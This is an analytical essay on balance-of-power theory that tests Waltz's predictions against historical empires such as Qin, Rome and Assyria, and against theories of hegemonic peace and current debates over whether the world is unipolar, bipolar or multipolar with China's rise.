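Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested Waltz's claim on systems that other scholars had neglected. They reasoned that because scholars had built the theory from European history, more European evidence might refute it but could not show that it held elsewhere. The eight studies they gathered run from the Assyrian empire of 900 BCE to East Asia in 1900, and also cover the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, ancient China, Rome (two chapters), and the Americas between 1400 and 1800.

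The editors counted a group of states as a system if each had to take the others into account. A system was balanced if it had two or more great powers. Hegemony meant that one state effectively controlled other states' foreign policy, and the editors asked how much of the system it controlled. They called a system hierarchical if one state dominated most of it. Requiring domination of the whole system would have excluded even the Roman Empire, which never subdued Parthia, the empire to its east.

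They counted an act as balancing only if it aimed to check a potential hegemon. A state that allied with the potential hegemon against a nearer enemy was bandwagoning, however much it feared that enemy. By this rule Poland bandwagoned when it joined NATO, whereas Walt would say it balanced against Russia.

The editors write that these systems ended in hegemony "over and over again". That alone would have refuted the theory, so they also looked for attempts at balancing that other factors had overwhelmed. They found some attempts, a few of which succeeded. A Greek alliance drove back the Persian invasion of 480 BCE, although only about thirty cities joined it and others fought for Persia. But Kaufman and colleagues found no general tendency towards balance. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents the research as a journal article.

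One objection is that the editors did not choose their cases at random. Assyria, Rome and Qin are famous because they won, so a sample that includes them will contain many empires. The editors partly met this objection by also testing the claim on a data set covering most of known international history. Waltz could also reply that all these empires eventually fell. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025) report in *U.S. Hegemony* that in most complex systems single states have risen above the rest, peaked and declined. But decline can take centuries, and a forecast that allows for such a delay is little help in judging whether anyone will check the strongest state in time to help the people living under it.

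Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they gave strong reasons to doubt that balance is the normal condition of international politics. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he allowed that a weaker theory might survive, in which states respond to one another's power but do not necessarily produce a balance, though most rival theories already accept that claim.

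### Qin and the Warring States

Waltz had cited the Warring States of ancient China as a place where his theory should hold, and for about three centuries it did. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates the system from 656 BCE, when the state of Qi led an alliance that stopped its southern neighbour, Chu. Jin later checked Chu as well, and Qi twice defeated Wei when Wei attacked its neighbours. In 340 BCE, a historian could reasonably have concluded that bids for domination always failed.

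Qin, in the far west, had long been one of the weaker great powers. From 356 BCE its government copied and extended reforms that other states, especially Wei, had tried. It gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence. It conscripted the whole male population, rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honours, and punished deserters with torture or death. Officials chosen on merit replaced the nobility, and they could reach every household through a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Between 356 and 221 BCE it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of them.

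Strategists in the other states proposed uniting against Qin, but those states responded to Qin's 51 wars with only eight alliances, and Qin defeated or broke up five of them. The other six states fought 27 wars among themselves in the same period, and Qin often attacked them while they were busy. For a long time it was not obvious that Qin was the state to fear, because Qi looked at least as strong until 288 BCE. Four years later, an alliance that Qin had encouraged crushed Qi, which removed the rival best able to resist.

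Qin's diplomats worked hard to keep the other states apart. In 312 BCE they offered the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li was about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with Qi. After he did so, they gave him only six li. He attacked Qin and lost 600 li. In 260 BCE, after failing for two years to beat Zhao, Qin bribed officials there to have a capable commander dismissed, then destroyed Zhao's army. Thirteen years later, after an allied army defeated Qin, Qin paid for a rumour that the army's general wanted his king's throne. He was removed, and no effective alliance formed again.

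The details of such stories may be unreliable, because many come from works that scholars compiled under the Han dynasty, which replaced Qin and had reason to portray it as treacherous. The sequence of wars and conquests is much better established.

Qin's armies also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that losing states could not recover. By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. It conquered them one by one between 230 and 221 BCE and turned them into prefectures and counties. Its victims had made this easier by building bureaucracies that Qin could take over.

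Hui uses China to explain why Europe stayed divided. French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. This produced large armies quickly but kept both close to bankruptcy, and neither could hold much of what it won. On her account, Europe kept its balance partly because its would-be conquerors were badly organised. Revolutionary France then introduced conscription and direct rule, but these methods were new enough to alarm everyone at once, and the countries Napoleon conquered had weaker administrations for him to take over. Hui does not think either outcome was inevitable, and two systems are too few to show which difference mattered most.

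### Rome and the Greek states

Greek governments helped bring Rome into their system. In the third century BCE three kingdoms dominated the eastern Mediterranean: Macedon, Egypt and the Seleucid empire in Asia. In 204 BCE a child inherited the Egyptian throne. Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's possessions, and Philip began campaigning in the Aegean. Rhodes and Pergamon, two middling states in his path, sent envoys to Rome in 201 BCE. Rome, which had just defeated Carthage and had only a foothold east of the Adriatic, went to war with Philip the next year and beat him in 197.

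The title of historian Arthur Eckstein's chapter on this crisis describes what the Greeks did as "balancing". To Rhodes, Philip and Antiochus were the potential hegemons. The book's editors warn that a state can sensibly side with a strong, distant power against a weaker neighbor, then find that it has helped that power overcome its most dangerous rival.

At first Rome behaved as well as its Greek friends could have hoped. In 196 BCE its commander announced at the Isthmian Games that the Greeks would be free, and within two years he had taken his army home. When the Aetolians, former allies of Rome, invited Antiochus into Greece, Rome drove him out, took much of Asia Minor from him, and gave most of it to Pergamon and Rhodes. That left Macedon as the only nearby state that could seriously resist Rome. Rome destroyed the Macedonian army in 168 BCE and abolished the monarchy.

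Rhodes had offered to mediate in that last war, and the Senate took this as disloyalty. It stripped Rhodes of the mainland territory it had granted twenty years earlier and set up a duty-free port at Delos. Rhodian envoys later complained that their harbour revenue had fallen from a million drachmas a year to 150,000. In Epirus, according to ancient accounts, Roman troops sacked seventy towns and enslaved 150,000 people. Rome also deported a thousand leading men of its ally, the Achaean League, to Italy. One of them was Polybius, whose history is the main source for this period. In 146 BCE a Roman army destroyed Corinth.

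### Assyria and Ming China

In 853 BCE a coalition of kings from Syria and its neighbours fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and held up its advance for several years. The coalition later broke up. From 745 BCE Assyrian kings turned conquered kingdoms into provinces and deported much of their population, and by 671 they had reached Egypt. They tried to govern Babylonia through client kings and by direct rule, but neither worked reliably, and in 689 one Assyrian king destroyed the city of Babylon. In 612 the Babylonians, together with the Medes from what is now Iran, took the Assyrian capital, Nineveh, and by 609 little remained of the empire.

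Ming China (1368–1644) dominated its neighbours mostly without annexing them. Korean and Vietnamese rulers sent tribute and sought the emperor's recognition but governed their own countries. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on East Asia, attributes the stability of this order to China's size, the trade it offered and shared ideas about rank. The main exception, the Ming annexation of Vietnam in 1407, supports his explanation. The Ming gave Vietnam up after twenty years of revolt, and its new rulers went back to sending tribute. The northern frontier was much less peaceful. The Ming fought the Mongols for generations, and the Manchus, another northern people, took Beijing in 1644.

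Like the United States after 1991, Ming China had overwhelming strength and seldom used it to take territory, which makes it a closer parallel than Qin. But this similarity does not show whether the Ming's neighbours deferred because they felt safe or because they saw no alternative.

### How a leader escapes checks

| Leader | Could rivals combine? | Could it absorb conquests? | Did powers enter from outside? |
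|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | Eight short-lived alliances | Yes, through prefectures and counties | None strong enough to matter |
| Rome in Greece | No, some invited Rome in | Yes, slowly, after decades of indirect control | Rome was the newcomer |
| Assyria | Briefly, in 853 BCE | Partly, but never Babylonia | The Medes |
| Napoleonic France | Several times from 1805, but not all the great powers together until 1813 | Poorly | Russia and Britain, from the edges |

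In each case, the leader gained because its rivals could not stay allied for long. This was partly a collective-action problem, but the rivals also wanted one another's land, and they often faced more than one possible conqueror, so blocking one meant helping another.

To build a lasting empire, a leading state had to govern the territory it conquered as well as win wars. Qin drew soldiers and taxes from each conquest and used them in the next. Assyria, by contrast, lost army after army in Babylonia. The states that built lasting empires could get more from a conquered province than they spent holding it. Kaufman and colleagues argue that a new method of administration can therefore change an international system quickly.

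The arrival of new powers is harder to interpret. The historian Ludwig Dehio thought that Europe stayed divided because Russia and the United States entered from its margins each time one state came close to dominating the centre. An expanding empire may also push the peoples on its borders to form states. But a newcomer can become the next hegemon, as Rome did. In 1519 the Tlaxcalans of central Mexico, enemies of the Aztecs, allied with a small Spanish force, and within a generation Spain ruled both peoples. Today's system covers the whole world, so no outside power can enter to check the leader, and any new rival will have to develop where the leader can observe it.

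### What unchecked rule meant for the conquered

If balances do not reliably return, Waltz was too confident in forecasting that they would. But he had more reason than he knew to warn against unbalanced power, because the strongest state may go unchecked for a very long time. Rome ruled Greece for centuries. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, only fifteen years after unification, but the Han dynasty rebuilt the same empire and ruled it, with one interruption, for some four hundred years.

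Much of the suffering came before any state had unchecked power. Qin slaughtered enemy armies while it still had rivals, and partly because it had them. Unification in 221 BCE ended the wars between the states, but Qin's government then demanded so much labour, tax and military service for new frontier wars that, in Hui's account, its subjects had little left to lose by rebelling.

Rome's treatment of the Greeks is better evidence that unbalanced power is dangerous, because Rome's conduct got worse as its rivals disappeared. It withdrew its army from Greece in 194 BCE, when the Seleucid king Antiochus III was still strong. By 167 nobody could resist it, and it punished even allies such as Rhodes for small offences. Lack of checks can't be the whole cause of Rome's harshness, since Roman armies sacked Syracuse in 212 BCE, when Hannibal was still in Italy and Rome was in danger. But fear of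 Hannibal can't explain the punishment of Rhodes, which came decades after his defeat.

Defenders of imperial peace have serious arguments, starting with the wars it replaced. China's great powers fought 95 wars in the 136 years before unification. Under Roman rule, few people in the Greek cities of 150 CE had ever seen an army fight. Edward Gibbon, the eighteenth-century historian of Rome, thought that people had never been happier than under the emperors who ruled between 96 and 180 CE. One of them, Trajan, came from Spain, which Rome had conquered, and in 212 CE Rome gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire.

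The comparison favors Rome more if it begins after the conquest and leaves out people who resisted Roman rule. When Judaea rebelled in 132 CE, the historian Cassius Dio wrote, Roman forces killed 580,000 people in battle alone. Ancient figures are unreliable, but archaeologists have found many settlements abandoned around that time. The peace also depended on who was emperor. Roman generals fought one another for the throne through much of the third century, and no outside power could stop them either.

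Rome's defenders also argue that the conquered eventually gained a share in the government that ruled them, and with it some claim on its protection. A modern dominant state does not offer this; the United States has not made Iraqis or Panamanians into citizens. American dominance has mostly not repeated the worst harms of ancient empire, but it also lacks the main benefit that might excuse them, so modern arguments for dominance have to rest on other grounds.

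### How far the cases apply to modern states

Conquest is probably much harder now. In farming societies, a conqueror who took land gained most of its wealth, but scholars disagree about whether an invader can still profit from occupying an industrial economy. People are also more attached to their nation than most subjects of Chu or Macedon seem to have been. Kaufman and colleagues expect strong local identities to make empires less stable, and nationalism helped end Europe's colonial empires after 1945. Vietnam's revolt against the Ming suggests that such resistance is older than modern nationalism, but it failed more often in the ancient cases.

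Nuclear weapons make the largest difference. Qin could take Zhao's land piece by piece because a beaten Zhao had no means of destroying Qin's capital. A nuclear-armed state can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's capital. No state in the eight studies had nuclear weapons, so the studies cannot show how a leader would behave towards rivals that did. They are more informative about weak states without nuclear arms or a protector. Nationalism made the occupation of Iraq after 2003 very costly to the United States in lives and money, but the invasion had already succeeded.

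## The case that one state's dominance keeps the peace

Gibbon's praise of Roman peace has modern counterparts. Several schools of political science hold that great powers fight each other least when one is far stronger than the rest. Some add that a leading state provides things everyone needs but no other state will supply, such as open markets in a slump. If these schools are right, the imbalance Waltz warned against is the safest arrangement people are likely to get.

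### Power transition theory

A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured international politics as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top. That state made most of the rules and benefits from them, as do its allies, so he called them satisfied. The danger comes from a large state that grew strong after others had set the rules and that resents them. This challenger cannot expect to win a war while the leader is far ahead. Once it draws level, either side could win, and war becomes more likely. Organski therefore thought a balance of power was dangerous and a wide gap kept the peace.

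Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by national output and counted two states as roughly equal when the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's. They then compared pairs of leading powers over periods of about twenty years, starting in 1860.

| Relation between the two powers | Pairs that fought | Pairs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly stronger | 0 | 4 |
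| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 0 | 6 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

If overtaking made no difference and the five fighting pairs were independent, the odds against all of them landing in the bottom row would be about sixty to one. But they were not independent, because they all came from four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

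In the table's middle row, all six pairs that were roughly equal, with neither overtaking the other, stayed at peace. On this evidence, a steady balance was as safe as a steady lead and only overtaking was dangerous, so Waltz could have accepted the whole table.

The results of later tests depended on how researchers measured power. In 1988, Houweling and Siccama repeated the study with an index of five factors instead of output alone and got markedly different results. They found that overtaking was linked to war among great powers in general, not only among the top contenders.

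DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged that research on power transition theory had progressed overall but was weak on who starts wars between rising and dominant states, when and why. Levy still thought so twenty years later in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues 2020), which discusses a book by Steve Chan that attacks the theory. Levy's review shows how unsettled the theory's basic claims are. Organski first said that the challenger attacks before it catches up with the dominant state, but he and Kugler later said that it attacks afterwards. A book by their followers in 2000 reported that war was more likely before the challenger overtook the dominant state than after.

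Levy points out that a challenger has little reason to attack while it is still weaker, since it can wait until it is stronger. The declining leader has the stronger motive, because its chances get worse every year. Organski's followers reply that a leader would not start a preventive war, because that would break its own rules and upset its allies. Levy finds this unconvincing, but another reviewer, Patrick Rhamey, cites a 2003 study that found leaders attack less often than challengers that have already overtaken them.

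Who starts a war between a dominant state and its challenger determines which side the evidence supports. If the challenger starts it, a secure leader would have prevented it. If the leader starts it to avoid losing its place, the war results partly from its wish to stay unchecked, which supports Waltz's argument. *The Past and Future of War* identifies the most aggressive states as rising powers that want recognition and dominant powers that want hegemony, and gives Louis XIV's France as an example of the latter.

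The First World War fits the theory badly. The United States passed Britain in output between 1875 and 1880, so Germany was not overtaking the strongest economy in 1914. Defenders of the theory usually answer that the United States was not yet part of the central group of competing powers. But Levy and Chan also argue that Germany's main fear was Russia, and that its naval race with Britain was largely over by 1912.

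Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized a simpler version of the argument in *Destined for War* (2017). He called it Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. Allison counted sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. His list includes both regional and global struggles for first place, which may not carry the same risk. The two cases that began after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, both stayed peaceful. Twelve out of sixteen is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of war between two nuclear powers today.

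Chan is right that a transfer of power is neither necessary nor sufficient for a great-power war. But as Levy says, this does not refute power transition theory, because a cause can make war much more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it.

### What a leader pays for

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger made a different case for dominance in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so severe because no country led the world economy. Until 1913 Britain had kept its markets open and lent abroad. By 1930 it could no longer afford to, and the United States, which could, raised its tariffs and cut its foreign lending. Kindleberger concluded that the world economy needs a country willing "to take on an undue share of the burdens of the system". After 1945 the United States did so by opening its market to European and Japanese goods, giving Western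 Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and paying for much of its defence. Scholars later called this argument hegemonic stability theory.

A leader might pay for a shared benefit when other states would not. If keeping a sea route safe costs 10 units a year, and the leader's trade gains 12 units from it while eight smaller states gain 2 each, the leader will pay the whole cost because it still comes out ahead. The others will use the route for free. If the leader then shrinks until it gains only 8, and the others grow until each gains 2.5, the route is still worth 28 units to the group, but no state will pay for it alone.

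Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) starts from this second situation. The declining leader could pay 6 units and two of the others 2 each, and all three would still profit, but each holds back for fear that the others will not pay. An international institution can reduce that fear by recording who has paid and by making a reputation for cheating damaging. Keohane argued that such institutions are easier to keep than to create, so cooperation that began under a dominant state could continue after its dominance ended. If he was right, the benefits Kindleberger described do not require one state to remain dominant permanently.

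The history also doesn't fit the theory neatly. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a chapter of Joshua Goldstein's *Long Cycles* (1988), reports that Timothy McKeown objects that the theory predicts poorly and suggests that countries open their markets when the world economy is doing well and close them in depressions, whoever leads. Goldstein also describes the work of the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who thought that dominant states favoured free trade because their own firms were the most efficient and would win. Even so, a country can do others a service while helping itself, as the leader in the example does, but the arrangement is at risk once the leader no longer benefits.

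Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), explained why a dominant state's order eventually breaks down. States grow at different rates, so the distribution of power gradually stops matching the order the leader built. A rising state will try to change that order once it expects to gain more than it would lose by trying. In the past, this usually led to what Gilpin called hegemonic war, which produced a new leader and new rules.

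Those who praise the peace under a dominant state tend to leave out the war that made it dominant. Wallerstein named three periods of true hegemony, Dutch, British and American, and found that a world war of about thirty years had secured each of them. The American lead after 1991 is a welcome exception, because the Soviet Union collapsed without a fight.

### Wohlforth's unipolar peace

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth applied the argument to the United States. He wrote that its lead was greater than that of any modern predecessor and, unlike theirs, covered every component of power. In his view this removed the two main causes of great-power war. No other state could hope to overtake the United States, so none would fight for first place. The other great powers had less reason to fight one another, because the United States could decide any quarrel it chose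 to enter.

Wohlforth expected American dominance to last, partly because of geography. Two oceans separate the United States from every plausible rival, while those rivals are next to one another. A country that armed to catch up would alarm its neighbours first, and they could turn to Washington for protection.

Waltz discussed Wohlforth's article in one sentence of his 2000 essay. He took it to mean that a balance would return but would take a long time, and repeated that his theory could not predict when. He had already conceded that American leadership kept a balance of power from forming in Europe. Robert Art, another realist, similarly argued that without American troops Western European states would start competing with one another for security. Waltz quoted a European diplomat who could agree on leadership by the United States but "not on one of our own". He thus accepted that dominance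 had suppressed rivalry in the region that had produced both world wars.

The record outside Europe after 1991 is harder to interpret because several possible causes of peace were present at once. Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, points out that the leading industrial powers had all become strong democracies, and suggests that similar political identities can weaken or even end the struggle for power between them. Nuclear weapons had also kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other under bipolarity. Long periods of peace have also occurred without a single dominant state, as between 1871 and 1914, when Europe's great powers did not fight one another.

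The Finnish political scientist Raimo Väyrynen made one of the few counts of wars between major powers that cover more than one leading state. He divided the years since 1825 into phases according to the rise and decline of British and then American hegemony, and listed the wars in each phase. The table totals the figures that Goldstein reproduces.

| Phase | Years | Wars between major powers | Battle deaths |
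|---|---|---|---|
| New leader rising | 1892–1929 | 3 | 9.2 million |
| New leader prevailing | 1825–45, 1929–48 | 2 | 15.0 million |
| Leader at its height | 1845–72, 1948–73 | 4 | 2.5 million |
| Leader declining | 1872–92, from 1973 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine wars began while a leader was at its height, although those years make up only about a third of the period. The leaders fought in some of these wars themselves, Britain in the Crimean War and the United States in Korea. So a dominant state did not make wars between major powers rarer. It may have made them smaller, since these four account for less than a tenth of the deaths. However, the death totals depend almost entirely on which phase the two world wars are assigned to, and other scholars date the phases differently. Goldstein also considers the period too short to settle much.

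### Whether a strong democracy can bind itself

John Ikenberry accepts that a very strong state alarms others, and asks how it can reassure them. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a country that has just won a major war knows its lead will shrink, so it can gain by offering weaker states a bargain. It accepts rules and gives them a say, and they accept its leadership instead of resisting it. The winner gives up some of what it could take now for an order that will still suit it when it is weaker.

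Ikenberry thinks that democracies are best at binding themselves. Foreign governments can follow their debates, lobby their legislators and see policy changes coming. Treaties approved by a legislature are also harder to drop. His main case is the settlement after 1945, when the United States tied itself to NATO and to the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944. Such ties address the commitment problem directly because they give weaker states something more reliable than a leader's good intentions.

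Waltz had already cited Bretton Woods in his 2000 essay, against scholars who thought institutions could act independently of the states that founded them. Under that system other governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 it owed far more than its gold could cover. On 15 August President Nixon stopped the exchange and put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports, without consulting the allies. He lifted the surcharge in December, once the main trading partners agreed to raise the value of their currencies.

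Waltz concluded that powerful states create institutions and keep them in their original form only while they serve those states' main interests, "or are thought to do so". He thought NATO showed this too. In 1991, when France and Germany were considering a European defence organisation of their own, an American official wrote to the European allies warning them against taking independent positions on defence, and they gave way. The alliance was supposed to bind the United States, but the United States could also use it to control the other members.

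The qualification about what states think weakens Waltz's case, because it makes the claim nearly impossible to refute. If a leading state keeps an institution, one can always say that the state thinks the institution is useful. A better test is whether a leading state ever obeys a ruling it dislikes. In December 2003 George W. Bush removed tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization had ruled against them. But the European Union was ready to retaliate with duties on American goods worth about $2 billion, chosen to hurt politically important U.S. states. The ruling worked because the European Union was strong enough to punish the United States for ignoring it.

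Recent withdrawals support Waltz more plainly. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization and, for the second time, the Paris climate agreement. Both withdrawals took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered the government to leave 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. He left out the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has enough votes to block major decisions, and the United Nations Security Council, where it has a veto.

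American governments of both parties, not only Trump's, blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The Paris climate agreement also shows a weakness in Ikenberry's reasoning about democracies. The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time after an election. Foreign governments could follow the elections and see the changes coming, but they could not prevent them.

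American institutions did constrain Trump in one respect. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them, and he then imposed new ones under a different law. American importers and states had brought the case, which concerned the powers of Congress, so foreign exporters benefited only incidentally.

Ikenberry's argument holds in a narrower form. For about seventy years the bargain was good enough that the richest countries preferred American leadership to opposing it, which is hard to explain with Waltz's theory. But the bargain held while American leaders thought it worthwhile. In the sea-route example, nobody can make the leader continue once it believes it gains less than 10.

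### Great-power peace and weak states

When Wohlforth called unipolarity peaceful, he meant that great powers would not fight one another. Waltz feared harm that would fall mostly on states too weak to resist, as in the American wars against small countries after 1990. Both can be right, just as Greek cities under Rome were peaceful but also at Rome's mercy.

Someone who cares most about preventing another world war could accept everything Waltz says about weak states and still prefer a dominant power. By Väyrynen's figures, the two world wars killed about 24 million people in battle alone, more than a hundred times the lowest estimates of Iraqi civilians killed by violence after 2003. Waltz has a good reply to this comparison only if nuclear weapons already prevent such wars, as he believed they did. If they do, dominance adds little to the peace among nuclear powers, and its dangers to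 everyone else matter more.

Weak peoples have also suffered when the great powers were rivals. The sociologist Albert Bergesen, whom Goldstein also discusses, found that colonial rule spread when the leading states were competing and shrank when one of them dominated, from 1820 to 1870 and again after 1945. But the decline in the first period came largely from the independence of Spanish and Portuguese America, and in the same years Britain, then the dominant state, conquered the Punjab and fought two wars to force China to trade.

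Power transition theory also gives less support to the claim that preponderance is safe than its supporters sometimes imply. If overtaking is dangerous, then so is the end of a lead, and every lead so far has ended. That danger is a reason to avoid sudden change, which counts as much against acquiring a huge lead as for defending one. Organski's theory also assumes that the leader is content with the existing order, but Chan argues that the United States has often tried to change it, and Levy calls this argument powerful. A leader that rewrites rules when they stop suiting it may create the resentful challenger that power transition theorists warn about.

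The best example of one power peacefully overtaking another is the United States overtaking Britain. Power transition theorists argue that it was peaceful because the United States was satisfied with the British order and wanted only a larger share of it. Relations were still tense at times, as in 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer, and in the dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895 and 1896. Britain settled the Venezuelan dispute partly because Germany, another rising power, had by then become a greater worry than the United States.

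## Whether unipolarity has ended as Waltz predicted

Waltz and the power transition theorists both expected the American lead to end. The power transition theorists thought it would end because other economies would grow faster. Waltz also expected other states to work against the United States, because they could not trust a state that nobody could check. China has become much stronger since he wrote in 2000, but this supports his prediction only if balancing contributed to its rise.

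### The forecast

Waltz predicted that "balances disrupted will one day be restored". He said the theory "cannot say when", but he expected the new balance to seem slow to people living through it and to come "in the blink of an eye" in historical perspective. He also thought that keeping the world unipolar would exceed America's resources "in the not very long run".

Waltz's candidates to become great powers were China, Japan, either the European Union or a German-led coalition, and, much later, Russia. He expected the change to come first in Asia. China would become a great power "even without trying very hard", so long as it stayed united and competently governed. Japan was closer to that status at the time because it had the world's second or third largest defence budget and could make the most advanced weapons.

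Waltz made his firmest prediction about Japan. He called it a "structural anomaly" for a country with a great power's economy to choose not to become a great power, and he thought such choices usually did not last long. He expected Japan to want its own nuclear forces as China and perhaps North Korea built theirs and American protection looked less certain. He also expected Japan's aversion to nuclear weapons to fade along with memories of the Second World War.

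| What Waltz expected in 2000 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| China's economy could grow by 7 to 9 per cent a year for another decade or more | It grew by about 10 per cent a year until 2010, then more slowly |
| China would become a great power | It has the second-largest military budget and, by some measures, the largest economy |
| Japan would rise alongside China and acquire nuclear weapons | It has none, and China spends several times as much on its forces |
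| Europe would count for little unless Germany led a coalition | Europe still relies on American forces, though Germany has begun to rearm |
| The world would become multipolar | Scholars dispute whether it has one, two or more great powers |

Japan has faced almost exactly the pressures Waltz described. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, China's arsenal has grown quickly, and American presidents have questioned the value of allies. In response, Japan has raised its defence budget and kept its alliance with the United States. In December 2025 a security official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, but the government repeated its long-standing policy against them. Japan may still change its mind, but the anomaly has already lasted for decades, since Japan had one of the world's three largest economies from the late 1960s until 2023.

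### How strong China is

In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) proposed a way to decide whether a country is a great power. She began with a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which scholars largely agree, then looked for the measures that best reproduced it. Gross domestic product (GDP) worked well, as did GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which reflects both size and wealth. GDP per head alone did not, because many small countries are rich.

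She then compared each past great power with the leading state of its time. The middle half of them had between 17 and 45 per cent of the leader's GDP, and the median was 27 per cent. A country can therefore compete dangerously with the leader while its economy is much smaller. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, gives these figures for America's two main rivals:

| Share of the American level | Soviet Union at its peak | China today |
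|---|---|---|
| GDP | 44% | 130% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | 16% | 36% |
| Military spending | 100% | 32% |

The Soviet Union spent as much as 14 per cent of its GDP on defence, a share it could not sustain. China spends about 2 per cent, so it could spend far more.

The 130 per cent figure must already allow for lower prices in China. At market exchange rates, China's GDP is a little under two-thirds of America's. China has about 4.1 times as many people, so its score on the combined measure would be 0.64 × 0.64 ÷ 4.1, or about 10 per cent. That is within Lind's normal range of 8 to 28 per cent for a great power, but below the Soviet peak. Adjusting for prices makes sense for soldiers' pay and ships built in Chinese yards, but less sense for anything China has to buy abroad. The 32 per cent for military spending appears to use exchange rates, so it probably understates what China's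 budget buys.

Little has changed since Waltz wrote if power is measured only by shares of military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States accounted for 37 per cent of world military spending in 2024, the same share as in 2000. NATO's share was 54 per cent in 1997 and 55 per cent in 2024, although its membership had doubled. China accounted for about 12 per cent in 2024. But the United States spreads its forces around the world, while China keeps most of its own near its coast.

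The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. The United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 by 2030.

Lind points to Chinese success in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and supercomputing, and says that China is competing for first place in many technology sectors. Advanced computer chips are the main gap. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best chips and the machines that make them, and Chinese firms have not yet caught up.

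### One great power, two or several

Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2008 that the United States had become too strong to balance, and they still thought so in 2023. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they accepted that its lead had shrunk over twenty years but placed it safely ahead of everyone else. *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), their answer to critics, defines polarity as the distribution of resources that states can use to pursue their aims. They find the world closer to unipolarity than to anything else on that definition, and cite the American armed forces, economy, technology firms and dominance of the world's alliances.

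Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, agreed that the United States was the most powerful country but argued that Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators suggested that unipolarity had ended. He called it "an artifact of the past".

Part of the disagreement is about what to compare China with. Brooks and Wohlforth measure how far it trails the United States, while Lind asks whether it resembles the runners-up of earlier periods. Lind's benchmark seems better for counting great powers, since the Soviet Union was also well behind economically and was still considered one. But the Soviet Union matched American military spending and had allied or client governments on several continents, whereas China has a formal defence treaty only with North Korea.

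Many political leaders say that the world is multipolar. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* lists Vladimir Putin, Emmanuel Macron and the UN secretary general among them, and objects that polarity is just the number of great powers. Lind acknowledges that middle powers such as Brazil, India and Turkey have become more important. Together they produced about 15 per cent of world output in 1990 and 30 per cent in 2022, and their share of military spending rose from 7 to 15 per cent. None of them passes both her economic and military thresholds. Germany and Japan pass only the economic one.

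She also leaves out Russia because, she argues, a great power would have defeated Ukraine. This is a weak argument, because the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan when both were superpowers. Her spending figures also do not capture the value of Russia's nuclear arsenal. But Russia has a small economy, and she is probably right that it could not dominate Western Europe as the Soviet Union threatened to.

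Kausikan (2023), a retired Singaporean diplomat, objects to the whole method in *Polarity Is What States Make of It*. He accepts that the United States will lead on many, perhaps most, economic and military measures for a long time, but calls this "beside the point" and the definition behind it largely obsolete. *Assumption Testing*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States embrace multipolarity by working with many partners and urging allies to take charge of their own defence.

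Waltz's warning depends less on the number of poles than on whether anyone can check the United States, and so far China can do so only near its own coast. Lind expects this to change. She quotes the political scientist Barry Posen's claim that under bipolarity "peripheries disappear", meaning that the two great powers compete everywhere. In December 2025 she described American military pressure near Venezuela partly as a warning to Latin American governments about close ties with Beijing. A month later the United States seized Venezuela's president. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy had to bargain because there were Soviet troops and missiles in Cuba.

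### Whether balancing changed the distribution

China's growth began with market reforms in 1978, thirteen years before the Soviet Union collapsed. At the time, its leaders feared the Soviet Union more than the United States. The United States aided that growth by opening its market to Chinese goods and supporting China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Chinese leaders would have wanted growth even if the United States had been weaker, so most of China's growth fails the test that Brooks and Wohlforth set for soft balancing.

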